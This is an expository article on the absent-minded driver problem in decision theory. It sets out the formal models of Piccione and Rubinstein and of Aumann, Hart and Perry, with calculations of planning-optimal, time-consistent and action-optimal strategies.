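# The absent-minded driver problem and its competing formal models

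## The driver's story and what it leaves open

The absent-minded driver problem in decision theory and game theory concerns a person who may have to make the same choice twice and who cannot tell, when he makes it, whether he has made it before. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced it as the main example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, a paper about forgetful decision makers. Game theorists, logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it ever since, as Milano and Perea (2024) recount in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They disagree about whether the plan that looks best before the trip still looks best on the road, and the answer depends a good deal on how one turns the story into a formal model.

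### The trip home

Late one evening, a man in a bar plans his drive home. The highway has two exits, and his house lies off the second. If he turns off at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. Getting home is worth 4. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back, but he can spend the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. The two intersections look alike to him, and he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows this about himself before he sets off. He cannot leave a note on the dashboard after the first exit, because Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids. They add that readers who doubt a driver could lose count at two intersections may imagine the seventeenth instead.

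The payoffs 0, 4 and 1 are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They represent the man's preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes, so he judges a risky plan by its average payoff. For example, he would be indifferent between a certain night at the motel and a gamble with one chance in four of getting home and three in four of landing in the disastrous area.

He would like to drive on at the first exit and turn off at the second, which would give him 4 for certain. He cannot carry out this plan because he cannot tell which exit he is at, so any instruction he gives himself in the bar must be the same for both exits. If he plans to turn off, he does so at the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to drive on, he passes both exits and gets 1. He therefore plans to drive on and settle for the motel.

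### The same problem as a tree

Game theorists write a problem like this in *extensive form*, which specifies who moves when, with what information and with which options. They usually draw it as a tree, though the story is distinct from any particular model of it. The driver's tree starts at the first intersection. Exiting there ends the trip (payoff 0). Continuing leads to the second intersection, where exiting leads home (payoff 4) and continuing leads to the motel (payoff 1). Piccione and Rubinstein define the tree through *histories*, lists of the actions the driver has taken so far. The empty list stands for the first intersection and the list (continue) for the second. The three complete trips are (exit), (continue, exit) and (continue, continue).

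The tree represents the driver's confusion by placing both intersections in one *information set*, a group of decision points that the person deciding cannot tell apart. Every point in an information set must offer the same options, because different options would let the person tell the points apart. A *pure strategy* names one action for each information set. The driver has one information set and two actions, so he has two pure strategies, which are the plans he considered in the bar. His tree also contains a path that continues at the first intersection and exits at the second, but no pure strategy produces it.

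A person has *perfect recall* if at each decision he remembers everything he knew and did before. Piccione and Rubinstein formalize this by defining a person's experience at a decision point as the sequence of information sets he has met and actions he has taken on the way there, ending with the present information set. Recall is perfect when all the points in any one information set share the same experience. At the first intersection, the driver's experience consists only of his information set. At the second, it consists of the information set, the action of continuing, and the information set again. These sequences differ, so the driver has *imperfect recall*. At the second intersection, he has forgotten that he already made a choice.

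Imperfect recall is often milder than the driver's. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a footballer taking a penalty who chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and has to choose again just before she kicks. Her shot works only if the two choices agree. She knows that she is making her second choice, so the two choices belong to different information sets. The driver doesn't know whether he is making his first or second choice, and a single trip can take him through the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*. In their formal definition, a decision problem exhibits it if some information set contains two histories, one of which is the beginning of the other.

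A driver can meet the definition of absent-mindedness without having a bad memory. He might picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to tell that the one in front of him is the seventeenth. The mathematician John Isbell, who studied such problems forty years before Piccione and Rubinstein, thought of the decision maker as an organisation whose many agents act on the same instructions.

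### Tossing a coin

Now let the driver leave the matter to chance. It turns out to make a great difference when he tosses the coin.

Suppose he tosses it in the bar. He then follows a *mixed strategy*, which randomises once, before the start, over complete plans. If he chooses "always continue" with probability q and "always exit" with probability 1 − q, he gets 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so his average payoff is q, which is at most 1. He still cannot get home, because both plans have him do the same thing at both intersections. In any decision problem, with or without forgetting, no mixed strategy can beat the best pure strategy, because an average of payoffs cannot exceed the largest of them. A mixed strategy also requires the person to hold on to the result of the toss for the rest of the problem. Tewolde and colleagues regard that as a form of memory, so they leave mixed strategies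 out of their analysis.

A *behavioural strategy* randomises afresh each time the person reaches a decision point. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, imagines a driver who has coins of different biases, tosses one at an intersection, and exits if it lands heads. Ideally she would use a coin that favours tails at the first exit and one that favours heads at the second, but she cannot tell the exits apart, so she has to use the same coin at both. Separate tosses of that coin can still come up tails and then heads, which takes her home.

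A fair coin already beats the motel. Half the time the driver exits at once and gets 0, a quarter of the time he gets home, and a quarter of the time he ends up at the motel, so his expected payoff is 4/4 + 1/4 = 1.25. For other coins, write p for the *continuation probability*, the probability that he goes straight on at an intersection. He turns off at the first exit with probability 1 − p, reaches the second and turns off there with probability p(1 − p), and drives past both with probability p². His expected payoff is

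U(p) = 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3.

| p | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/36 | 25/36 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

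Any coin with p strictly between 1/3 and 1 gives the driver a higher expected payoff than going to the motel for certain. The fair coin gives him his best chance of getting home, 1/4, but sends him to the disastrous area half the time. At p = 2/3, his chance of getting home falls slightly, to 2/9, and his chance of ending up in the disastrous area falls to 1/3. If the motel were worth nothing to him, the fair coin would be best.

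The value p = 2/3 is *planning-optimal*, meaning it gives the highest expected payoff as judged at the planning stage, before the trip. Schwarz calls this the simple calculation, and Milano and Perea begin from the same one. A driver who could remember whether he had already passed an intersection would do much better, with a payoff of 4. The problem arises at the action stage, when the driver has reached an intersection and asks himself whether 2/3 is still the right value.

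### Why randomising helps only the absent-minded

It is odd that a coin helps the driver, since he has no opponent to outguess, and in ordinary decision problems a person who maximises his expected payoff gains nothing by acting at random. Isbell explained the exception in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein reprove his result that, without absentmindedness, for every behavioural strategy there is a pure strategy that does at least as well.

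The proof starts with any behavioural strategy and changes it at one information set at a time, holding the rest fixed. Each path through the tree meets a given information set at most once, so the path's probability includes at most one action probability from that set, as a simple factor. The expected payoff is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the action probabilities at that set. It is largest when all the probability goes to the action with the largest weight, so replacing the randomisation with that action does not lower the payoff. Repeating this step at each information set removes all the randomisation.

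The penalty taker fits this pattern. Ignoring the goalkeeper, let a and b be the probabilities that she chooses left the first time and the second time. Her two choices agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). For any fixed b this is a straight line in a, so it is highest at a = 0 or a = 1 (or is flat), and she gains nothing by randomizing even though she is forgetful. Going left both times makes her choices agree for certain, while tossing a fair coin for each choice makes them agree only half the time.

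The proof fails for the driver because it assumes that a probability enters each path only once. He reaches the motel with probability p² and gets home with probability p(1 − p), and he cannot raise p at one intersection without raising it at the other. His expected payoff is therefore quadratic in p and can be higher at an intermediate value than at 0 or 1.

The second half of Isbell's result is that, for any tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better than every pure strategy. Such a tree must contain a path on which the person takes two different actions at the same information set. If the payoff is 1 at the end of that path and 0 at every other end, pure strategies yield 0 because they never follow the path. A behavioural strategy that gives every action a positive probability sometimes follows it, so its expected payoff is above 0. For the driver, this path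 is the one that leads home.

This half guarantees only that suitable payoffs exist. With other payoffs, an absent-minded person may not benefit from tossing a coin either. If the motel is worth m instead of 1, the driver's expected payoff is 4p − (4 − m)p². Once m is at least 2, half the value of getting home, this payoff is highest at p = 1, so the driver should always continue.

The two ways of randomising also give different results here. *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall* (Hillas and Kvasov, 2018) sets out when they are equivalent. If a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy can be replaced by a behavioural strategy that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, as Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. Isbell showed that players can also replace behavioural strategies with mixed ones as long as no path meets an information set more than once. Neither replacement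 is always possible for the driver. The coin with p = 2/3 brings him home two times in nine, but no mixture of his two pure plans ever brings him home. Conversely, a toss in the bar can send him to the disastrous area half the time and to the motel the other half, but no coin tossed at each intersection can match this, because any coin with some chance of each result will sometimes take him home. Hillas and Kvasov also allow players to combine the two methods, so the driver might draw a coin at random in the bar and then toss it at each intersection. This gains him nothing over 4/3, for the same reason that no mixed strategy beats the best pure one.

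### From Kuhn to the 1997 symposium

Kuhn drew the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in the early 1950s, in work that gave extensive-form games their standard definition. His definition allowed for players who forget, but, as Hillas and Kvasov note, it also required that no play of the game meet an information set more than once, which excludes the absent-minded driver. Isbell dropped this requirement and called games that satisfy it *linear* and the wider class *nonlinear*. These names fit the straight lines and curves of the last few paragraphs.

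Few people followed him. Steve Alpern studied the wider class in 1988, calling them "repetitive games". The theorists who developed the main refinements of equilibrium, among them Reinhard Selten in 1975 and David Kreps and Robert Wilson in 1982, explicitly confined their definitions to games with perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein found only a handful of papers on games without perfect recall. They guessed that this was because nobody was sure how to interpret such games.

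In 1997 the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* devoted a special issue to the subject. It contained Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, their reply to commentators, and responses by Pierpaolo Battigalli, Itzhak Gilboa, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern, Barton Lipman and, jointly, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. In the reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) insist that the driver, one of six examples in the original paper, was never its centre, though they had expected him to get most of the attention. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, welcomed the example as "provocative and worth having" but called the analysis questionable and denied that the example contained any paradox or inconsistency.

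Imperfect recall has since found practical uses. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, cite poker, where computer programs became competitive with expert players after researchers began working with simplified versions of the game, and did best when the simplified player had imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues explain that a program that drops unimportant details of the past can represent the present in more detail.

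### Four questions about the driver

Piccione and Rubinstein objected that the extensive form does not fully describe the driver's problem. Two theorists can agree on the tree, all three payoffs and the information set, and still make different assumptions about the driver. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein list four things that the usual reading of the model leaves unspecified: what decisions the person can make, when he makes them, whether he can change his strategy while carrying it out, and whether he can use random devices.

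The omission is harmless for people with perfect recall. By a well-known result, a strategy under perfect recall is optimal beforehand exactly when it remains optimal at every information set the person reaches. For example, a driver who can count exits gets home whether he plans in the bar to continue and then exit or decides only when he sees the first exit. It also makes no difference whether he can revise his plan or toss coins to choose.

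Each of these details can matter for the absent-minded driver, including what he can decide. A choice at an intersection might settle only what he does there, or also what he will do at the next intersection if he reaches one. Piccione and Rubinstein also ask whether a person can decide when to decide, for example by putting the question off in the bar and taking it up on the highway.

When the driver makes his decision is a separate question. The story opens in a bar, so he can plan before he sets out, and the calculation that gave 2/3 applies to that planning stage. A modeller could equally well start with a driver who is already on the road, has made no plan, and has to choose when he sees an exit, and the decision tree would be exactly the same.

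If the driver did make a plan, he may or may not be free to drop it at an intersection. If he is free and does drop it, the modeler must specify whether he can change his mind again at the next intersection and which plan he will believe he is following there, since he won't remember having been at an intersection before. Halpern's contribution to the special issue proposed a richer model for this purpose, with a language for stating what the driver knows about the strategy in use.

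The driver's best expected payoff is 4/3 if he can use a coin to decide and 1 if he can't. Aumann, Hart and Perry did not find the version without a coin particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, that this set need not include a coin, and that the example is most paradoxical when the driver has none.

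## One tree with one driver: Piccione and Rubinstein's model

Piccione and Rubinstein choose one set of answers to these questions. Their driver makes a plan in the bar and still remembers it on the highway. When he reaches an intersection, he reviews the plan and assumes he will also apply whatever he decides now at the next intersection, if there is one. They analyze his problem first without a coin and then with one, and in both cases the plan that was best in the bar no longer looks best on the road.

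### The parts of the model

A decision problem consists of five objects, (H, u, C, ρ, I). H is a finite set of histories. It includes the empty history ∅, and for every longer history it also includes that history with the last action removed, so nobody can reach a point without passing the earlier ones. A history is terminal if no history in H extends it, and the function u gives each terminal history its payoff. C is the set of histories after which chance moves, and ρ gives the probabilities of those moves. The person decides after every other nonterminal history, and I divides these decision points into information sets.

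C is empty because nothing on the driver's highway happens by chance. H has five members. Two are the intersections, ∅ and (continue), and the other three are the complete trips, to which u assigns the payoffs 0, 4 and 1. I has a single member, the information set {∅, (continue)}, so the plan to exit includes exiting at the second intersection, even though a driver who follows it never gets that far.

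The tree does not specify the probability that the driver is at one intersection rather than the other, so he has to work that out from the plan he remembers. If he planned to exit, he can infer that any intersection he sees is the first, even though the two look the same to him. The information set represents what he can tell by looking and does not include such inferences.

Researchers still use this model. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), a study of the value of information, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both use trees of this kind and cite Piccione and Rubinstein for background. Tewolde and colleagues give an example equivalent to a longer highway, with three intersections that look alike. Leaving at the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and leaving earlier is worth 0. The expected payoff is 10p²(1 − p)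 + p³, which reaches its maximum of about 1.83 at p = 20/27, or about 0.74. With the extra intersection, the payoff is a cubic in p instead of a quadratic. In general, finding the best plan under imperfect recall means maximising a polynomial, possibly in many variables, and no known method does this efficiently in every case.

Translating the story into a tree can go wrong. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, asked three OpenAI language models, all now several generations old, to turn written descriptions of games into trees. None produced a correct tree for the absent-minded driver from the description alone. When the researchers had the models work out the information sets first and then correct their own coding errors, GPT-4 got the tree right in four of five attempts, GPT-4o in two and GPT-3.5 in none.

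### The driver without a coin

If the driver cannot randomize, his best plan is to continue at both intersections, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an intersection, he knows that this plan takes him through both on every trip, and he has no reason to think he is at one rather than the other. He therefore assigns probability α = 1/2 to being at the first. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection or 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 2. If he keeps to his plan, he gets 1, so exiting now looks better.

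Exiting is worth 4(1 − α) to him, which is more than 1 whenever α is below 3/4, so the comparison does not depend on α being exactly 1/2.

Suppose he is persuaded and decides to exit. An earlier intersection would have looked just like this one, so he would have reasoned the same way there and left the highway. Since he is still on it, this intersection must be the first, where exiting leads to the disastrous area, so he should continue. But then he would have decided to continue at an earlier intersection too, so he may well have passed one already. That puts α back at 1/2 and makes exiting worth 2 again. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the reasoning has become circular, since planning either action gives him a reason to switch to the other.

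The figure of 2 is also odd, because a driver who exits whenever exiting seems to be worth 2 leaves at the first intersection every time and gets 0. To average 2, he would have to exit at the first intersection half the time and at the second the other half. He cannot do this by following the same rule at both.

### The driver with a coin

A coin raises the driver's payoff but does not remove the difficulty. Suppose he planned on p = 2/3, reaches an intersection, and considers using some other p from here on. If he is at the first intersection, the whole trip lies ahead, and any p is worth what it was worth in the bar, p² + 4p(1 − p). If he is at the second, he will end up at the motel with probability p and at home with probability 1 − p, which is worth p + 4(1 − p). He does not know which case he is in, so his expected payoff is

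α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)].

The slope of this expression in p is 7α − 3 − 6αp, which is zero at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). If α is below 3/7, that value is negative. The payoff then falls all the way as p rises, and he does best to exit for certain. His best choice is therefore

p = max{0, (7α − 3)/(6α)}.

The formula gives 2/3 only when α = 1, so the driver still finds his plan from the bar optimal only if he is certain, on seeing an intersection, that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein call this belief unreasonable, since a driver who continues two times out of three will often reach the second intersection.

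### Deriving the frequency belief

Piccione and Rubinstein get a value for α from the plan itself. They imagine the driver making the same trip over and over, and they set α equal to the share of all his visits to an intersection that are visits to the first. Take 300 trips with p = 2/3. He comes to the first intersection 300 times and to the second about 200 times, so 300 of roughly 500 visits are to the first, and α = 3/5. For any p, he reaches the second intersection p times as often as the first. The ratio of α to 1 − α is therefore 1 to p, which gives

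α = 1/(1 + p).

Piccione and Rubinstein call a belief formed in this way *consistent* with the strategy. The general definition covers any information set that the strategy reaches with positive probability. The probability of being at a particular history in the set is the probability that the strategy leads to that history, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all histories in the set.

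Without absentmindedness, this formula is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. A single trip can then pass through at most one history in the set, so the sum in the denominator is the probability of reaching the set. The driver's two histories do not exclude each other, because every trip that reaches the second intersection has also passed the first. His sum is 1 + p, the average number of intersections he visits per trip, which is usually more than 1 and so cannot be a probability. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) accordingly distinguishes the reach probability of an information set, which is 1 for the driver, from its visit frequency, which is 1 + p. It uses the name Generalized Thirding for the frequency belief.

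The same α also follows from ordinary conditional probability if we treat the time as something the driver is unsure about. Piccione and Rubinstein do this for another of their examples, and the same steps work for the highway. Suppose each action takes one unit of time and the driver thinks the two moments are equally likely to be the present one. With probability 1/2 it is the first moment and he is at the first intersection. With probability p/2 it is the second moment and he is at the second intersection, since he gets there only if he continued. Otherwise, it is the second moment and he has already turned off. When he sees an intersection he rules out that last case, so α = (1/2)/(1/2 + p/2) = 1/(1 + p).

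They also found the Z-consistent belief, α = 1 − p/2, reasonable, and the driver would want to abandon p = 2/3 on that belief too.

### Why the second intersection weighs more on the road

At α = 3/5 the formula gives p = 1/3. The driver planned to continue with probability 2/3 but would now prefer to continue with probability 1/3. He now calculates that keeping p = 2/3 is worth (3/5)(4/3) + (2/5)(2) = 1.6, while switching to p = 1/3 is worth (3/5)(1) + (2/5)(3) = 1.8.

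The reason for the change can be seen in the effect of a slightly higher p at each intersection. Continuing at the first intersection gives him an expected payoff of 4 − 3p, or 2 when p = 2/3, while exiting gives him 0. Continuing at the second lowers his payoff by 3, the difference between home and the motel. Seen from the bar, he reaches the second intersection two times out of three, so the expected loss there is 2. This exactly offsets the gain at the first, which is why 2/3 was the best plan.

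At an intersection he averages over two cases. If he is at the first, both effects still lie ahead and cancel as before. If he is at the second, the gain is behind him and only the loss of 3 remains. The average is a loss, so he wants a lower p. He has counted his choice at the second intersection twice, once as a future choice seen from the first intersection and once as his present choice. The driver described by Aumann, Hart and Perry, who controls only his present choice, counts it once and has no reason to depart from 2/3.

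### The only time-consistent plan

Switching to 1/3 does not resolve the conflict, because a driver who had planned on p = 1/3 all along would have α = 3/4 at an intersection and would then prefer p = 1/2. In general, substituting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula shows that a driver who planned on p prefers to use 2/3 − p/2 once he reaches an intersection.

| Planned p | Belief α | Worth in the bar | Worth at the intersection if he keeps it | p he would now prefer | Worth of switching |
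|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1.50 | 1/2 | 1.56 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.19 | 1.64 | 4/9 | 1.64 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 5/12 | 1.68 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1/3 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 2.04 |

The driver is content with his plan only if p = 2/3 − p/2, which means p = 4/9. He wants to raise a lower p and reduce a higher one. Piccione and Rubinstein state the same result as exiting with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, this plan has an expected payoff of 4(4/9) − 3(4/9)² = 32/27, or about 1.19. The planning-optimal p = 2/3 yields 4/3, or 36/27, so a driver who adopts the plan he will not want to change gives up a ninth of the payoff he could have expected.

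Piccione and Rubinstein call such a plan *time consistent*. A behavioural strategy is time consistent if, at every information set the person reaches with positive probability, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. He calculates expected payoffs using a belief consistent with the original strategy. The driver keeps α fixed while he varies p because his old plan brought him to this intersection, and a new one can affect only what happens from here on.

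The definition of time consistency does not refer to the planning stage, so a time-consistent strategy can be a poor plan. Under perfect recall, a strategy is time consistent exactly when it is planning-optimal. But the driver has only one time-consistent strategy and only one planning-optimal strategy, and they are different.

The definition also assumes that the driver has a good deal of self-control. When he compares 2/3 with 1/3 at the first intersection, he assumes that he would stick to 1/3 at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that this would be naive in a driver who knows he can revise the plan again. They call time consistency a strong test of a plan and say that it does not depend on any model of how people decide at an intersection. In their reply to the commentators, they added another test, which involves a computer program that the driver may replace, and again only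 p = 4/9 passes.

### When the best plan involves no coin

The driver without a coin lacks a useful tool, and the driver with one follows a randomised plan, which is unusual for a lone decision maker. Either feature might explain the problem, but Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 4 removes both. A person chooses left or right up to three times. He cannot tell the first choice from the second, but he recognises the third. Going left three times is worth 1, going left and then right twice is worth 3, and every other course is worth 0.

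He would like to collect the 3, but for that he would have to choose differently at two points that he cannot tell apart. Let x be the probability that he chooses left at each of those two points, and y the probability that he chooses left at the third. His expected payoff is

x²y + 3x(1 − x)(1 − y).

This is a weighted average of x² and 3x(1 − x), with weights y and 1 − y. The second term is never more than 3/4, while x² reaches 1 at x = 1. He therefore does best by going left every time, for a payoff of 1, and randomizing can only lower his payoff.

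When he arrives at one of the first two choices, he gives each probability 1/2, because his plan takes him through both. Suppose he switches to going right from here on. If this is the first choice, he gets 0, and if it is the second, he gets 3. The average is 1.5, which beats the 1 he would get from his plan. So the best plan fails the driver's test again, this time in a problem where he could toss coins but would gain nothing by doing so.

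Milder forgetting can also make a person want to abandon his best plan. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person learns the result of a chance event and then either stops or goes on to choose between left and right. By the time he makes that second choice, he has forgotten the result. His best plan beforehand is to stop after one result and to go on and turn right after the other. But if he gets the result after which he planned to stop, he would rather go on and turn left. This change of mind is less mysterious than the driver's, because the person has learned something he did not know when he planned. His only problem is that he will forget it before the second choice. If he can decide between left and right after learning the result, and later remember that decision, he does better than someone who must decide everything in advance.

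Piccione and Rubinstein prove that planning-optimal and time-consistent strategies coincide in a wider class of problems than those with perfect recall. Problems in this class must have no absentmindedness, and any two histories that are in the same information set but split at a chance move must have passed through the same information sets. The example with the forgotten result violates the second condition because the person was at one information set after one result and at a different one after the other. The forgetful penalty taker's problem satisfies it because it has no chance moves. Provided she can settle both her choices at once, reviewing her plan before the whistle gives her no reason to change it.

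### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to two principles of rational choice. Under the first, a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it when the time comes to act, unless his information or tastes have changed. Under the second, a person should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs. The principles do not conflict for someone with perfect recall, but they do for the driver. Keeping to his plan means p = 2/3 (or, without a coin, continuing), while maximising on his beliefs at the intersection means p = 1/3 (or exiting).

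Economists have long studied people who fail to carry out their plans. Usually the cause is a change of taste, as when someone who resolved at night to get up early prefers to stay in bed when the alarm rings. It can also be news about something outside the person's control, as when rain cancels a picnic. But the driver's preferences are the same as they were in the bar, and he knew before he set off that he would reach an intersection, so arriving there gives him no news. The only thing that happens between planning and acting is that he reaches a place where he is to carry out the plan.

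On the road, the driver can ask which intersection he is at, a question he could not ask in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein do not count his having to form a belief about this as new information. If we do count it, the principle about keeping plans no longer applies to him, so he can change his plan without violating it.

### No firm resolution

At the end of their paper, Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the planning-optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". This advice applies to a driver who can bind himself in the bar, but it leaves open what a driver who can't should do at an intersection. They write that they have no firm view on the paradox itself. Earlier, they examined resolving the paradox by dividing the driver into separate selves who each control a single turn. They also mention giving up maximising expected payoffs at information sets like his, on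 the ground that Savage's theory of choice requires states of the world that do not depend on what the person does.

In their reply to the commentaries on the paradox, Piccione and Rubinstein describe themselves as "still confused about its resolution". They were not surprised that specific assumptions about the driver make the paradox disappear, but the commentators had made different assumptions, and Piccione and Rubinstein saw no compelling reason to prefer any of them. Most of the proposals lead back to the planning-optimal strategy, p = 2/3, but Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman gave arguments that another strategy could be reasonable.

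## A driver who controls only his present turn: Aumann, Hart and Perry

The driver who prefers p = 1/3 on the road assumes that his decision at this intersection will also apply at the next one. Aumann, Hart and Perry reject that assumption. Their driver controls only what he does at the current intersection, so he has no reason to abandon the p = 2/3 he chose in the bar. The December 1996 revision of *The Absent-Minded Driver* changed its description of Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis from "unsound" to "questionable".

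The idea also appears in the paper Aumann, Hart and Perry were criticising, where Piccione and Rubinstein call it the modified multiself approach. They thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that helped to shape it. Piccione and Rubinstein offered it as one possible way to resolve the paradox, whereas Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that it is the only correct way to analyse the problem.

### What the driver can decide

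The approach descends from Robert Strotz's 1956 work on people whose tastes change over time. Strotz treated such a person as a series of selves, each of whom chooses for one occasion and takes account of what the others will do. The usual version assigns one self to each information set. The driver has only one information set, so a single self would control both intersections, and the answer would again be p = 4/9. The modified version gives him a separate self for each visit to an intersection.

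Aumann, Hart and Perry start from three premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply. The premises are that a driver at an intersection can determine his action "only there, and not at the other intersection", that whatever reasoning holds at one intersection must also hold at the other, and that the driver knows this.

The driver cannot act at the other intersection, so he treats his continuation probability there as a fixed number, q, and chooses only his present continuation probability, r. He reasons the same way at both intersections, so r and q must be equal. Because he knows this, he can use q to judge where he probably is and what will happen if he drives on. A continuation probability is *action-optimal* if a driver who expects to use it at the other intersection can do no better than to use it at this one.

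"The other intersection" may be ahead of him or behind him, so q describes what he will do later if he is at the first intersection, or what he did earlier if he is at the second.

### The payoff at an intersection

The driver's frequency belief is now α = 1/(1 + q). It does not depend on r, because his present choice cannot affect whether he has already passed an intersection.

If he is at the first intersection, exiting is worth 0. Continuing takes him to the second, where he turns off for home with probability 1 − q and drives on to the motel with probability q, so continuing is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. If he is at the second intersection, exiting is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1, so a coin that continues with probability r is worth 4 − 3r. Weighting the two cases by 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q), he expects

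[r(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3r)]/(1 + q) = [4q + r(4 − 6q)]/(1 + q).

For any given q this is a straight line in r, and its direction depends on the sign of 4 − 6q.

Suppose the driver assumes that he exits at the other intersection, so that q = 0. He must then be at the first one, since he would never have got past it. Continuing is worth 4 to him, because he will exit at the second and get home. But he would reason the same way there and drive on, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that he assumes q = 1. Exiting now looks better than continuing (2 against 1), as it did for the driver without a coin. But he would reason the same way at the other intersection and exit there too, so this assumption also fails.

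At q = 2/3 the term in r disappears, so the driver expects 8/5 whatever he does. Continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore as good as any other choice, and if he does so, his assumption about the other intersection is correct.

| q at the other intersection | Belief α | Worth of exiting now | Worth of continuing now | Best action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.50 | Continue |
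| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.23 | 2.15 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.60 | 1.60 | Either |
| 5/6 | 6/11 | 1.82 | 1.27 | Exit |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Exit |

Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent plan, p = 4/9, fails here because a driver who expects to continue with probability 4/9 at the other intersection would do better to continue for certain at this one.

The driver's indifference at 2/3 is typical. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that, for someone who controls only the present action, a random choice is best exactly when every action it might select is also best. Randomizing at an intersection is therefore never strictly better than the best single action, although it is strictly better as a plan made in the bar.

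Schwarz finds this troubling because a driver who may just as well exit, continue or toss any coin, and who knows that the same is true at the other intersection, seems to have no reason to be confident that he uses 2/3 there. The calculation on the road cannot justify that confidence, but his memory of settling on 2/3 in the bar can, since he finds at the intersection that he would gain nothing by departing from that plan. Action-optimality therefore works well for testing a plan he already has, but poorly for finding one.

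### Why the plan survives the trip

The planning payoff has a slope of 4 − 6p. Continuing at the first intersection gains the driver 4 − 3p, while continuing at the second, which he reaches with probability p, loses him 3. On the road, he weights the same gain and loss by the probability that he is at each intersection, so the slope is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

The planning slope is thus the action-stage slope multiplied by 1 + p, the expected number of visits to an intersection. When planning in the bar, the driver adds up the effects of a change over all his visits, while on the road he averages them. The sum and the average have the same sign, so if a small change in p offers no gain in the bar, a change at the present turn offers none on the road.

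The same holds in every finite decision problem. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in their Proposition 3 that any planning-optimal behavioural strategy is also action-optimal. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) likewise call this "a general phenomenon" in *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note about a person who is driven past the exits and only places bets.

The proof can be illustrated with the driver's problem by treating the probability of continuing, c, and the probability of exiting, e, as separate variables that, for now, need not add up to 1. The expected payoff is 4ce + c². Its derivative is 4e + 2c with respect to c, and 4c with respect to e. The trip to the motel contributes 2c to the derivative with respect to c because the driver continues twice on that trip and could change his choice at either turn.

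Each derivative is the sum, over the intersections, of the chance of reaching the intersection times the payoff from choosing the action there and following the plan afterwards. For exiting, this is 1 × 0 at the first intersection plus c × 4 at the second, or 4c. Dividing by the expected number of visits turns the chances of reaching the intersections into the frequency belief, and the derivatives into the worth of exiting and of continuing. At p = 2/3 both derivatives are 8/3, and dividing by 5/3 gives the 8/5 in the table.

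Suppose a plan includes an action that looks worse on the road than another action at the same information set. The better action then has the larger derivative, so shifting a little probability to it would raise the expected payoff as calculated in the bar. The plan was therefore not planning-optimal.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the result fails if the driver holds the Z-consistent belief instead of the frequency belief that the proof needs. At p = 2/3, the Z-consistent belief is α = 2/3, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would want to continue for certain. With the Z-consistent belief, the only plan he would not want to abandon is p ≈ 0.74.

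The proof also needs a coin whose bias the driver can adjust a little at a time. Wei Dai (2009) notes, in a blog post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that a driver with no coin has no action-optimal plan, because neither continuing at both intersections nor exiting at both passes the test. Limiting the driver to his present turn therefore doesn't solve the problem when he has no coin. A driver with only a fair coin, which he can toss once per intersection, is hardly better off. His best plan is to toss it each time, but at an intersection he values that plan at 5/3 and continuing for certain at 2.

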